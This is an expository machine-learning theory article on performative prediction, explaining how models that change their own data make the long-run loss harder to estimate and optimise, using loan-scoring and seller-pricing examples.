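# Why the long-run loss of a model that changes its own data is harder to optimise than the immediate one

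## What is a performative loss, and what changes when the population reacts gradually?

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory that studies models whose use changes the data they later face. For example, a navigation app predicts that a side road will be clear, drivers turn onto it, and the road fills up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence like "I promise", which does something instead of describing something. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would influence the activity it was about, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. The mathematical framework comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*.

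Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, describe how a bank that uses a model to decide on loans can run into the same trouble. In the bank's old records, people with more open credit lines repaid more often, so the model gives them higher scores. Once the bank starts using the model, some applicants open more credit lines to improve their chances. An extra credit line doesn't make anybody better at repaying, so the old pattern weakens and the model's predictions get worse. But opening credit lines takes time, and so does finding out that they help, so in the first month the applicants look much as they did before. A year later they may look quite different, and their finances may settle only after that. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add that some groups hear about new criteria sooner than others,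 so the data can keep shifting even while the bank's model stays the same.

The bank wants the model that does best once everyone has adapted, but after a month its data come from people who have barely begun to adapt.

### The loss when people react at once

Write $\theta$ for the model, meaning the number or list of numbers that fixes its behaviour. Write $z$ for one piece of data, such as an applicant's finances together with whether the loan was a good one, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss of model $\theta$ on $z$, a score that is higher the worse the model does. Ordinary machine learning looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed distribution with a distribution map $D$, a rule that assigns to each model $\theta$ the distribution $D(\theta)$ that appears when $\theta$ is in use. The performative loss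 (their term is performative risk) is then the average loss of a model on the data that the model itself brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The model appears twice in this formula, so changing $\theta$ changes both the applicants' scores and the applicants' data. The bank can therefore lower its performative loss by fitting the present data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by pushing people towards data that are easier to fit, which they call steering.

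A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative loss. A *stable* model is the best choice for the distribution it produces, though another model might have a lower loss on the distribution that it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the model forecasts the chance of heads as $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true chance is $\tfrac12 + aX + b\theta X$, where $a$ is the coin's own bias and $b$ is how strongly the forecast shifts the chance. With squared error as the loss, a stable forecast must match the chance it brings about, so $\theta = a + b\theta$, which gives $\theta = a/(1-b)$. Minimising the performative loss gives $\theta = a/(1-2b)$.

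Take $a = b = 0.2$. When $X = +1$, the stable model forecasts heads with a chance of 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. The optimal model's forecast is too high, but it makes the coin more predictable, and the average squared error drops from 0.188 to 0.183. The difference in error is small here but need not be in general.

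A learner can check whether its current model is stable by seeing whether any other model has a lower loss on the data collected under the current one. It can't check for optimality with those data alone, because they don't show how people would respond to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

The most important assumption here is that the same model always induces the same distribution, regardless of when it is deployed or what came before. Such a setting is called *stateless*. A deployment means putting a model $\theta$ into use for one round and collecting data from the population's response. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the formalism doesn't specify how long people take to respond. Traffic may settle into a new pattern within hours of a change to a navigation system, while loan applicants may need years to adjust.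 Whether a problem counts as stateless therefore depends partly on how long a round lasts. A bank that collected data once a decade could probably treat its applicants as reacting immediately, but it would learn very slowly.

### The transition map

To handle shorter rounds, Brown and colleagues let the new distribution depend on the old one as well as on the model. If $d_{t-1}$ is the distribution after round $t-1$ and the learner deploys $\theta_t$, the next distribution is

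$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t).$$

The rule $\mathrm{Tr}$ is called the *transition map*. It stays the same over time, and the learner does not know it in advance. The distribution $d_{t-1}$ is called the *state* of the population, and such a problem is called *stateful*.

The main case is geometric decay, in which the new distribution is a mixture of the old one and the one that the model would induce if everybody reacted at once:

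$$\mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta) = \lambda d + (1-\lambda)D(\theta), \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1.$$

The *persistence* $\lambda$ is the share of the gap to the long-run distribution that remains after one more deployment. When $\lambda = 0$, earlier distributions have no effect and the problem is stateless again. After $n$ deployments of the same model the distribution is $\lambda^n d + (1-\lambda^n)D(\theta)$, so at a persistence of 0.9 about 35% of the original gap remains after ten deployments.

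Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, suggest interpreting $1-\lambda$ as the fraction of the population that becomes aware of the model in use in each round. Their application is street parking, where many cities announce new prices every quarter. Drivers respond slowly because they haven't noticed the change or because changing their routine is a nuisance.

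Geometric decay is only one possible transition map. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, the population consists of several equal groups. The first responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on, which roughly represents how news spreads through a population.

### Why the population settles

The data may never settle down, even if the bank keeps the same model for ever. A transition map could send the population back and forth between two distributions, in which case there is no long-run distribution. Brown and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the map is a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks distances between distributions.

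The distance in question is the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance, $W_1$. Picture each distribution as a heap of sand; $W_1$ is the least work, in mass times distance carried, that turns one heap into the other. The map is a contraction if there is a $\lambda < 1$ such that, for every model $\theta$ and any two distributions $d$ and $d'$,

$$W_1\big(\mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta),\,\mathrm{Tr}(d';\theta)\big) \le \lambda\, W_1(d,d').$$

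The condition means that two populations with different histories grow more alike in every round in which they face the same model. Geometric decay meets it, and $\lambda$ here is the persistence, because both populations mix in the same share of $D(\theta)$ and so can differ only in the part that carries over.

Banach's fixed point theorem then gives each model exactly one long-run distribution, which the population approaches from any starting point. The argument is short enough to go through:

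1. Deploy $\theta$ over and over, starting from $d_0$. The move from $d_1$ to $d_2$ is at most $\lambda$ times as large as the move from $d_0$ to $d_1$, the next is at most $\lambda^2$ times as large, and so on.
2. All the moves still to come after round $t$ therefore add up to at most $\lambda^t/(1-\lambda)$ times the first move. This goes to zero, so the distributions close in on a limit $d_\theta$. (The space of distributions with a finite mean is complete under $W_1$, so the limit exists.)
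3. The map leaves $d_\theta$ unchanged. If it left a second distribution unchanged too, the distance between the two would be at most $\lambda$ times itself, and the only such distance is zero.

The distance to $d_\theta$ also falls by at least the factor $\lambda$ in each round, which makes waiting a possible strategy.

Contraction is sufficient for this but not necessary. The map with the lagging groups is not a contraction in Brown and colleagues' sense, yet it settles completely once the slowest group has caught up. A more serious worry is that real populations may not follow a fixed transition map. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify this in practice, and they suggest reading their guarantees as conditional statements. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, drop the assumption that the learner causes all the change. In their model,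 the data are a mixture of a response to the model and an outside influence, such as seasons or government policy, that drifts on its own. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers data that can depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. In either setting, there may be no single distribution for the population to settle into. The claim about long-run loss needs one, so contraction is assumed from here on.

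### The long-run loss

With $d_\theta$ in hand, the target is easy to define. The *long-run loss* of a model is its average loss on its own long-run distribution,

$$L^*(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim d_\theta}[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

and the *long-run optimum* is the single model with the lowest $L^*$. A stable model, in the stateful setting, is one that has the lowest loss on its own long-run distribution $d_\theta$ when that distribution is held fixed. The retraining methods that most of the early literature studied head for stable models, not for the optimum.

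The *one-round loss* is the average loss in a single deployment, $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim d_t}[\ell(z;\theta_t)]$, starting from whatever state the population was in. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) calls this "stateful performative risk".

Under geometric decay, the long-run distribution $d_\theta$ is $D(\theta)$, whatever the persistence. So $L^*$ is the same function as the stateless performative loss, with the same optimum. A slower reaction changes only what the learner can observe of that function.

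### A seller and a price

A small example makes it possible to calculate everything by hand. A seller posts a price $\theta$ between 0 and 10 in each round. Demand in a round is random, with an average $\mu_t$ that follows

$$\mu_t = \lambda\mu_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)(10 - \theta_t), \qquad \lambda = 0.9.$$

The seller posts the price, customers respond by one step, and then the seller observes demand. Izzo and colleagues use the same order of events. The loss is minus the revenue, so the average loss is $-\theta_t\mu_t$.

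If the seller keeps the price at $\theta$, average demand approaches $10-\theta$. Long-run revenue is then $\theta(10-\theta)$, so the long-run loss is $L^*(\theta) = -\theta(10-\theta)$. The long-run optimum is a price of 5, which brings in a revenue of 25. The only stable price is 10, where nobody buys and revenue is zero. At any lower price, long-run demand is positive, so a seller who takes that demand as given expects to earn more by raising the price.

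Suppose the price has been 2 for a long time, so that average demand is 8 and revenue is 16. The seller then raises the price to 5. In the first round, demand is $0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 5 = 7.7$ and revenue is 38.5. After ten rounds at the new price, demand is about 6.05 and revenue is about 30, and they are still falling towards 5 and 25. The one-round loss of the price 5 was $-38.5$, and its long-run loss is $-25$.

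This is the one-dimensional case of a test problem in Izzo and colleagues, where the long-run mean is $A\theta + b$ for a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$, and the optimum is $-\tfrac12 A^{-1}b$. Setting $A = -1$ and $b = 10$ gives the seller. They write $\delta$ for $1-\lambda$ in this problem. Their populations shift a bell curve as a whole, whereas geometric decay mixes an old distribution with a new one, but the mean obeys the same equation in both cases, and only the mean matters when the loss is proportional to demand. The pricing example comes from the same three researchers' earlier paper on the stateless case, *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021). The example is still used as a benchmark, and *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) has a version with many prices and random purchase counts.

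The example is a very simple optimisation problem because long-run revenue has a single peak and one number, $\mu_t$, describes the whole state. Any trouble the seller has in finding the price of 5 comes from noise or from customers responding slowly.

### The claim

Four more terms are necessary to state what Izzo and colleagues said about such problems.

An *unbiased estimate* is a measurement that may be too high or too low by chance, but whose average over many repetitions equals the quantity being estimated. Collecting more data reduces this noise but would not remove a bias. The seller's sales in one round are an unbiased estimate of that round's average demand $\mu_t$.

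In optimisation theory, an *oracle* is an idealised source of information that an algorithm can query. It returns either a function's value at a chosen point or the function's gradient there, which is the direction and steepness of its slope. An unbiased oracle returns results that are noisy but correct on average. Algorithms that use only function values are called zeroth-order or derivative-free methods.

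In a *bandit problem*, someone repeatedly chooses among actions, and each reward depends only on the action chosen in that round. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts do not depend on which machine the gambler played before.

In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), an action brings an immediate reward and also moves the system into a new state, from which the next action is chosen. Reinforcement learning is largely the study of how to act well in an MDP without knowing its rules in advance. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe stateless performative prediction as close to a bandit problem with a continuous range of actions. They map the stateful version onto an MDP, with the current data distribution as the state and the deployed model as the action.

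In December 2021, Izzo, Ying and Zou claimed that when the population reacts gradually, a single deployment no longer gives even an unbiased estimate of the long-run loss. They likened the added difficulty to the step from bandit problems to Markov decision processes. The claim about bias can be proved or refuted mathematically, but the comparison is an analogy. They gave it one sentence, as motivation for a new algorithm, and proposed no measure of difficulty by which to check it.

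## What does one deployment reveal when the population reacts at once?

Suppose that all the bank's applicants react to a new model before the bank collects any data. The bank deploys $\theta$ and records $m$ applicants, $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and each record comes from $D(\theta)$. The bank knows its own loss function, so it can calculate the average loss over the sample:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PR}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

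Each term in the sum has mean $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$, which is $\mathrm{PR}(\theta)$ by definition, so their average does too. A single deployment therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the performative loss at $\theta$. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) and *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) both start from this estimate. The immediate reaction matters here only because it ensures that the data come from $D(\theta)$. Izzo and colleagues pointed out in December 2021 that earlier methods for finding an optimal model all assumed an immediate reaction.

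In the pricing example, an immediate reaction means $\lambda = 0$, so average demand is $10-\theta$ in the same round. A seller who posts a price of 2 earns 16 on average in that round, and would earn the same average in each later round if the price stayed at 2.

A value at one point doesn't tell the seller whether to raise or lower the price, though. For that the seller needs the gradient.

### A gradient from one value

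Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, consider a company that decides every week how much to spend on each of several advertising channels. The company sees only its total profit, and conditions may change before it can try a different budget. The paper shows that one profit measurement per week is enough for a form of gradient descent if the company adds a small random change to its budget.

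Applied to a model with $d$ parameters, the method works as follows:

1. Pick a direction $u$ at random, uniformly from all vectors of length 1.
2. Deploy $\theta + \delta u$ instead of $\theta$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number. (It has nothing to do with the $\delta$ that Izzo and colleagues write for $1-\lambda$.)
3. Multiply the measured loss by $(d/\delta)u$. The result is the gradient estimate $g = \frac{d}{\delta}\,\widehat{\mathrm{PR}}(\theta+\delta u)\,u$.

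It isn't obvious why this should work, but the case of one parameter is easy to check. Here $u$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, so the mean of $g$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{PR}(\theta+\delta)}{\delta} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{PR}(\theta-\delta)}{\delta} = \frac{\mathrm{PR}(\theta+\delta)-\mathrm{PR}(\theta-\delta)}{2\delta}.$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this is the exact slope of a smoothed loss $\mathrm{PR}_\delta$, whose value at $\theta$ is the average of $\mathrm{PR}$ between $\theta-\delta$ and $\theta+\delta$. With more parameters, the smoothed loss is the average over a ball of radius $\delta$, and the same result follows from Stokes' theorem. The factor $d/\delta$ is the ratio of the ball's surface area to its volume.

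So $g$ is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $\mathrm{PR}_\delta$, but a slightly biased estimate of the gradient of $\mathrm{PR}$. Liu, Li and Wai (2023) note in *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data* that this bias is at most proportional to $\delta$ if the gradient of $\mathrm{PR}$ changes smoothly.

A small $\delta$ keeps the bias low but makes the estimate much noisier. At a price of 2, the slope of the seller's performative loss $-\theta(10-\theta)$ is $-6$. Take $\delta = 0.5$ and ignore random variation in demand. Half the time the seller posts 2.5, earns 18.75 and calculates $g = -37.5$. The other half the seller posts 1.5, earns 12.75 and calculates $g = 25.5$. These average to the correct slope of $-6$, but neither is close to it. With $\delta = 0.1$ the two estimates are $-165.9$ and $153.9$, so the spread is about five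 times larger and the variance about 25 times larger. In general the variance grows as $1/\delta^2$. Liu and colleagues give the extreme example of a loss that always equals a constant $c$. Its gradient is zero, yet every estimate has length $d|c|/\delta$.

The seller can remove some of the spread in the estimates by subtracting a baseline from the measured loss. The direction $u$ averages to zero, so subtracting a constant doesn't change the mean of $g$. If the seller uses the known loss of $-16$ at the price of 2, the two estimates for $\delta = 0.5$ become $-5.5$ and $-6.5$. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) likewise adds a variance-reduction parameter to the one-point estimate. But a baseline can't remove the randomness in demand itself. If demand has a standard deviation of 1, it adds an error to $g$ with a standard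 deviation of 5 at a posted price of 2.5 ($\delta = 0.5$) and 21 at a posted price of 2.1 ($\delta = 0.1$).

### Why the usual remedy fails

The gradient of the performative loss has two parts, one for learning, with the data held fixed, and one for steering, as the data move. Write $\mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\theta)$ for the loss of a model $\theta$ on the data that another model $\varphi$ brings about. The performative loss is the case where the two models are the same, $\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)$. If $D(\theta)$ has a density $p_\theta$, the product rule gives

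$$\nabla\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)]}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)]}_{\text{steering}}.$$

For the seller at a price of 2, the learning term is $-8$, since raising the price by 1 would bring in 8 more from the present demand of 8. The steering term is $+2$, since the same rise would reduce demand by one unit, worth 2. One deployment gives an unbiased estimate of the learning term, but the steering term depends on how the density would change with the price, which the learner doesn't know.

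When the data do not depend on the model, there is a standard way to avoid the large variance. The learner scores two models on the same sample and uses the difference:

$$\frac{d}{\delta}\big[\ell(\theta+\delta u;z)-\ell(\theta;z)\big]u.$$

The subtracted loss then averages to zero after multiplication by $u$, and most of the noise cancels. Liu and colleagues explain why this doesn't work in performative prediction. The sample comes from $D(\theta+\delta u)$, so it depends on $u$, and the subtracted loss multiplied by $u$ no longer averages to zero. Its average is approximately the steering term, so subtracting it leaves little more than the learning term.

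The seller posts a price of 2.5, finds a demand of 7.5, and calculates what a price of 2 would have earned from the same demand. This gives an estimate of $-7.5$ for the slope of the loss. Repeating the calculation from a price of 1.5 and a demand of 8.5 gives $-8.5$. The average is $-8$, but the true slope is $-6$. A seller who followed this estimate would keep raising the price up to the stable price of 10.

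The bias disappears if the learner deploys both models and collects a separate sample for each. But the random errors in the two samples are independent, so they don't cancel, and Liu and colleagues prove that the variance is still at least of order $d^2/\delta^2$. They also tested the shared-sample and separate-sample versions on a one-dimensional problem where the data reacted gradually and the learner waited before each measurement. The shared-sample version settled at a point where the gradient was not zero, while the separate-sample version reached a point where it was. The separate-sample version used twice as many samples per update as the one-point estimate.

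Liu and colleagues believe that this makes derivative-free methods fundamentally slower when the data react. To bring the length of the gradient below a target $\tau$, such methods need about $\tau^{-4}$ samples when the data don't react, and their own method for reacting data needs about $\tau^{-6}$. Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, got the same $\tau^{-6}$ for the stateless problem, and $\tau^{-5}$ if the second derivatives of the loss also change smoothly. At these rates, halving the target takes 16 times as much data if the data don't react, and 64 times as much if they do, or 32 times with the extra smoothness. Liu and colleagues didn't assume that smoothness, so the two results are compatible, but an exponent of 6 is not a limit for all such problems.

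Hikima and Takeda's method averages over several random directions before each update. This reduces the dependence on the number of parameters, $d$, to $d^2$, from $d^4$ or more in earlier work that allowed equally general losses. Each direction requires two deployments. Wang, Chakraborty and Shanbhag (2026), in *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing*, replaced the random directions with a different kind of random perturbation. For convex losses with kinks, the number of updates then grows as $d$ instead of $d^2$. The number of function evaluations still grows as $d^2$, so the improvement may matter less to a bank, whose main expense is the evaluations.

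### When the loss is convex

Even a perfect gradient leads to the optimum only if the gradient of the performative loss vanishes nowhere else. A convex function, which curves upwards everywhere, has this property. But the performative loss can be non-convex even if $\ell$ is convex in $\theta$ and the data respond in a very simple way.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which every data point equals $\varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is $-\beta\theta z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$. For any fixed $z$ this is a parabola with its lowest point at $\beta z/\gamma$. Substituting $z=\varepsilon\theta$ gives

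$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \left(\tfrac{\gamma}{2}-\varepsilon\beta\right)\theta^2,$$

which curves downwards if $\varepsilon > \gamma/(2\beta)$. Take $\gamma=\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$. Each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so the learner converges smoothly to $\theta=0$, which is the only stable model and has the *highest* performative loss of all.

Their general condition for convexity has four parts:

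- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex in $\theta$, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit by which $z$ changes.
- The distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive, meaning that $W_1(D(\theta),D(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$.
- The problem satisfies *mixture dominance*. For any fixed model, the loss on the data that a blend of $\theta$ and $\theta'$ brings about is no higher than the loss on the same blend of $D(\theta)$ and $D(\theta')$.

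If all four hold and $\varepsilon\le\gamma/(2\beta)$, the performative loss is convex. The case with one parameter and enough smoothness shows where the 2 comes from. The second derivative of $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)$ is the curvature in the model, plus the curvature in the data, plus twice the mixed derivative. Strong convexity makes the curvature in the model at least $\gamma$, and mixture dominance makes the curvature in the data at least zero. The mixed derivative is at least $-\varepsilon\beta$, because moving $\theta$ by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the gradient by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. The sum is therefore at least $\gamma-2\varepsilon\beta$.

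The downward parabola shows that the threshold is the best possible without further assumptions. But the condition covers the worst possible sign of the mixed derivative, and many problems that fail it are still convex. The seller's loss $-\theta z$ is linear in $\theta$, so $\gamma=0$ and the condition fails for even the slightest reaction, yet the performative loss $\theta^2-10\theta$ is convex. Miller and colleagues also describe an election forecast that shifts the vote margin by a linear function of the model. With squared error, its performative loss is convex no matter how strongly voters react.

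Chen and colleagues handle some of the remaining cases by changing variables. They assume the performative loss is convex in the parameters of the induced distribution, but not necessarily in those of the model. Their algorithm chooses a target distribution and searches for a model that induces it. The regret grows as $N^{5/6}$ in the number of samples $N$, up to other factors, so the average regret per sample goes to zero, but slowly.

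### Estimating how the data move

Izzo and colleagues, in their earlier paper on the stateless case, proposed estimating the steering term directly. Their method, performative gradient descent, assumes that the learner knows the general form of the density but not how its parameters depend on the model. For example, the learner might know that demand has a normal distribution with a fixed variance and an unknown mean $f(\theta)$. The method then works as follows:

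1. For the first few rounds, update the model with the learning term alone, so that there are several past deployments to compare.
2. In each later round, estimate $f(\theta)$ from the new sample. In the example this is just the average demand.
3. Compare this estimate and the current model with those from recent rounds to estimate the derivative $df/d\theta$.
4. Use the derivative to calculate the steering term, add the learning term, and take a gradient step.

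If the seller saw average demand fall from 8 to 7 when the price rose from 2 to 3, the estimated derivative is $-1$. The steering term at a price $\theta$ is then $\theta$, which is correct.

The accuracy of the derivative depends on the size of the steps. If two successive models are far apart, $f$ may curve between them. If they are close together, the learner divides the errors in the two estimates of $f$ by a very small number, which magnifies them. For a one-dimensional normal distribution, Izzo and colleagues proved that the method approaches a point with almost zero gradient, and that progress stops after roughly $e^{-4/5}$ rounds, where $e$ is the largest error in the estimates of $f$. In a simulation with five goods and a price cap of 5, the prices at first moved in the wrong direction, as they did under ordinary repeated gradient descent. After the steering term was introduced,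 they reversed direction and converged to the optimum. Repeated full retraining left all five prices at the cap.

Miller and colleagues assume that the data distributions form a location family, meaning that the model shifts the data by an unknown linear function of $\theta$. The learner first deploys random models to estimate this function by least squares, then minimises the estimated performative loss without further deployments. Getting within $\Delta$ of the lowest loss takes on the order of $d/\Delta$ samples if the data have about as many dimensions as the model, compared with about $d^2/\Delta^2$ for generic derivative-free methods. In a simulation of credit scoring with weak reactions, their method needed a few thousand samples, while a derivative-free method hadn't fully converged after a million.

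However, the simulated applicants did follow a location family, which favours the method that assumes one. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish such a method's statistical error, which comes from a finite sample, from its misspecification error, which comes from assuming the wrong kind of distribution map. More data reduce only the statistical error. Derivative-free methods are slower, but they have no misspecification error of this kind.

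### Scoring models that the learner has not deployed

The methods so far that use only loss values discard most of the information a deployment provides. Jagadeesan and colleagues observe that the learner sees the whole sample and knows the loss function, so it can score any other model on the same data. One deployment of $\varphi$ therefore gives an unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\theta)$ for every $\theta$. They call this *performative feedback*. In a bandit problem, the learner would see only the loss of the deployed model.

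The score of an undeployed model is not its performative loss, because the data would have been different if the learner had deployed it. But the error has a limit. If the loss changes by at most $L_z$ for each unit by which $z$ changes, and the distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive, then

$$\big|\mathrm{PR}(\theta)-\mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\theta)\big|\le L_z\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\varphi\|.$$

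Suppose the seller has posted only the price 2, has found an average demand of 8, and knows that average demand changes by at most 1 for each unit change in price. At a price of 0.5, a demand of 8 would bring in 4. Demand could rise by at most 1.5, which would add 0.75 and bring the total to at most 4.75. A price of 2 earns 16, so the seller can rule out 0.5 without trying it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm applies this idea systematically. It deploys a coarse grid of models, discards every model whose lowest possible loss is clearly above the best loss that some other model is sure to achieve, and repeats the process with a finer grid on what remains. The regret after $T$ deployments is the total performative loss beyond what the optimal model would have suffered, and it is at most of order

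$$\sqrt{T} + T^{\frac{k+1}{k+2}}\,(L_z\varepsilon)^{\frac{k}{k+2}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $k$ is the zooming dimension, which describes how quickly the number of distinct near-optimal models grows as the grid gets finer. It is never more than $d$, and it can be much smaller if the loss rises steeply away from the optimum. The full bound also falls with the number of samples per deployment, and rises with the Rademacher complexity of the losses, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. This complexity matters because one sample has to give accurate scores for all the models at the same time.

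A standard bandit algorithm has a similar bound, but with $L_\theta + L_z\varepsilon$ in place of $L_z\varepsilon$, where $L_\theta$ is how fast the loss can change with the model when the data are fixed. Performative feedback removes $L_\theta$ because the learner can calculate that part of the change. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, only the $\sqrt{T}$ term from sampling error remains in the new bound. If the data don't react at all, a single deployment with a large enough sample is enough to compare every model. For very flexible classes of models, though, the Rademacher complexity can make the new bound worse than the bandit bound.

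The algorithm works even if the performative loss is not convex, but it needs the values of $L_z$ and $\varepsilon$ in advance and can be very slow when there are many parameters. The guaranteed gap between its final model and the optimum shrinks as $T^{-1/(k+2)}$, so with $k = 10$, halving the gap takes 4,096 times as many deployments. For location families, Jagadeesan and colleagues avoid this slow rate by learning the linear shift directly, which reduces the regret to about $\sqrt{T}$, again without assuming convexity.

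## Why does one deployment give no unbiased estimate of the long-run loss?

The long-run loss of $\theta$ is an average over $d_\theta$. The data from a deployment of $\theta$ come from this distribution if people react immediately. But if they react gradually, the data from round $t$ come from $d_t$, which still contains part of the old population, so the data don't give an unbiased estimate of the long-run loss.

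In the stateful problem, a learner can't observe the long-run loss by deploying a model once, so, as Izzo and colleagues wrote, "we no longer even have direct access to an unbiased estimate" of it. They argued that without an unbiased oracle for this loss, derivative-free methods are "ineffective". That is too strong, because one such method eventually found the optimum in their own spam-filter simulation.

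One deployment gives no unbiased estimate of the long-run loss because the learner can influence the state only through the models it deploys. A seller can post a price of 7, for example, but can't immediately observe how customers behave after years at that price.

If the population has already settled under $\theta$, then $d_t = d_\theta$, and one more deployment of $\theta$ does give an unbiased estimate of $L^*(\theta)$. The claim that one deployment gives no such estimate therefore concerns models other than the current one, and a learner has to evaluate those to improve. The claim also assumes that data come from real deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a learner with a good simulation of the settled population can sample from it immediately.

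### The size of the bias

Suppose the seller has charged 4 for a long time, so that average demand is 6 and revenue is 24. The seller then raises the price to 7. In the first round, average demand is $0.9\times 6 + 0.1\times 3 = 5.7$ and revenue rises to 39.9. But long-run demand at a price of 7 is 3, so long-run revenue is 21, which is less than the original 24.

After $k$ rounds at the new price, average demand is $3 + 3\times 0.9^k$, so revenue is $21 + 21\times 0.9^k$. Long-run revenue is 21, so the bias is $21 \times 0.9^k$. It is 18.9 in the first round and 7.3 in the tenth, and revenue doesn't fall below the old 24 until round 19. The seller's total revenue since the change stays above what the old price would have earned for 62 rounds. Raising the price is therefore a mistake by the standard of long-run loss, although it would be right for a seller who planned to close the shop within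 those 62 rounds.

The same calculation works for any loss under geometric decay. After $k$ deployments of $\theta$, the distribution is $\lambda^k d_0 + (1-\lambda^k)d_\theta$, and the average over a mixture is the mixture of the averages. So

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim d_k}[\ell(z;\theta)] - L^*(\theta) = \lambda^k\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim d_0}[\ell(z;\theta)] - L^*(\theta)\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the model's loss on the old population and its loss on the population it will eventually bring about. If the seller's customers had settled under a price $\varphi$, the bias in the revenue at a new price $\theta$ is $\lambda^k\theta(\theta-\varphi)$. The bias is positive for a price increase and negative for a cut, so a cut that increases long-run revenue can look like a failure. If the seller cuts the price from 8 to 5, revenue drops from 16 to 11.5 in the first round, although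 it will eventually reach 25.

For other transition maps that are contractions, there is a bound instead of a formula: if the loss changes by at most $L_z$ per unit change in $z$, the bias after $k$ rounds is at most $L_z\lambda^k W_1(d_0,d_\theta)$. This follows because $W_1$ is also the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all functions with slope at most 1, which is how Ray and colleagues define it.

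### Two worlds with the same data

So far this only proves that the obvious estimate is biased. Perhaps a cleverer calculation could correct the bias using the same data. To see that none can, compare two worlds in which customers behave differently:

$$\text{World A:}\quad \mu_t = 0.9\,\mu_{t-1} + 0.1\,(10-\theta_t)$$

$$\text{World B:}\quad \mu_t = 0.5\,\mu_{t-1} + 0.5\,(6.8-0.2\,\theta_t)$$

World A is the usual pricing example. In world B customers react faster, but they care less about the price.

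| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence $\lambda$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Long-run demand at a price of 4 | 6 | 6 |
| First-round demand at a price of 7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Long-run demand at a price of 7 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Long-run revenue at a price of 7 | 21 | 37.8 |

If demand varies randomly around its average in the same way in worlds A and B, a seller who has charged 4 for years and then charges 7 for one round gets data with the same distribution in both.

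An estimator is any rule that turns these data into a number. Since the data have the same distribution in both worlds, the estimator has the same average, $e$, in both. It is unbiased in world A only if $e = 21$ and in world B only if $e = 37.8$, so whatever $e$ is, the bias is at least 8.4 in at least one of the worlds. The old price of 4 earns 24, so the seller should go back to it in world A but keep the price of 7 in world B.

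Testing a different price wouldn't help. Starting from a demand of 6, first-round demand is $6.4 - 0.1\theta$ in both worlds, for every price $\theta$. A chain with shops in a thousand separate towns could test a different price in each and would still learn only this line. First-round demand falls by 0.1 per unit of price, which is $1-\lambda$ times the fall in long-run demand, and one round doesn't reveal these two factors separately. They are 0.1 and 1 in world A, and 0.5 and 0.2 in world B.

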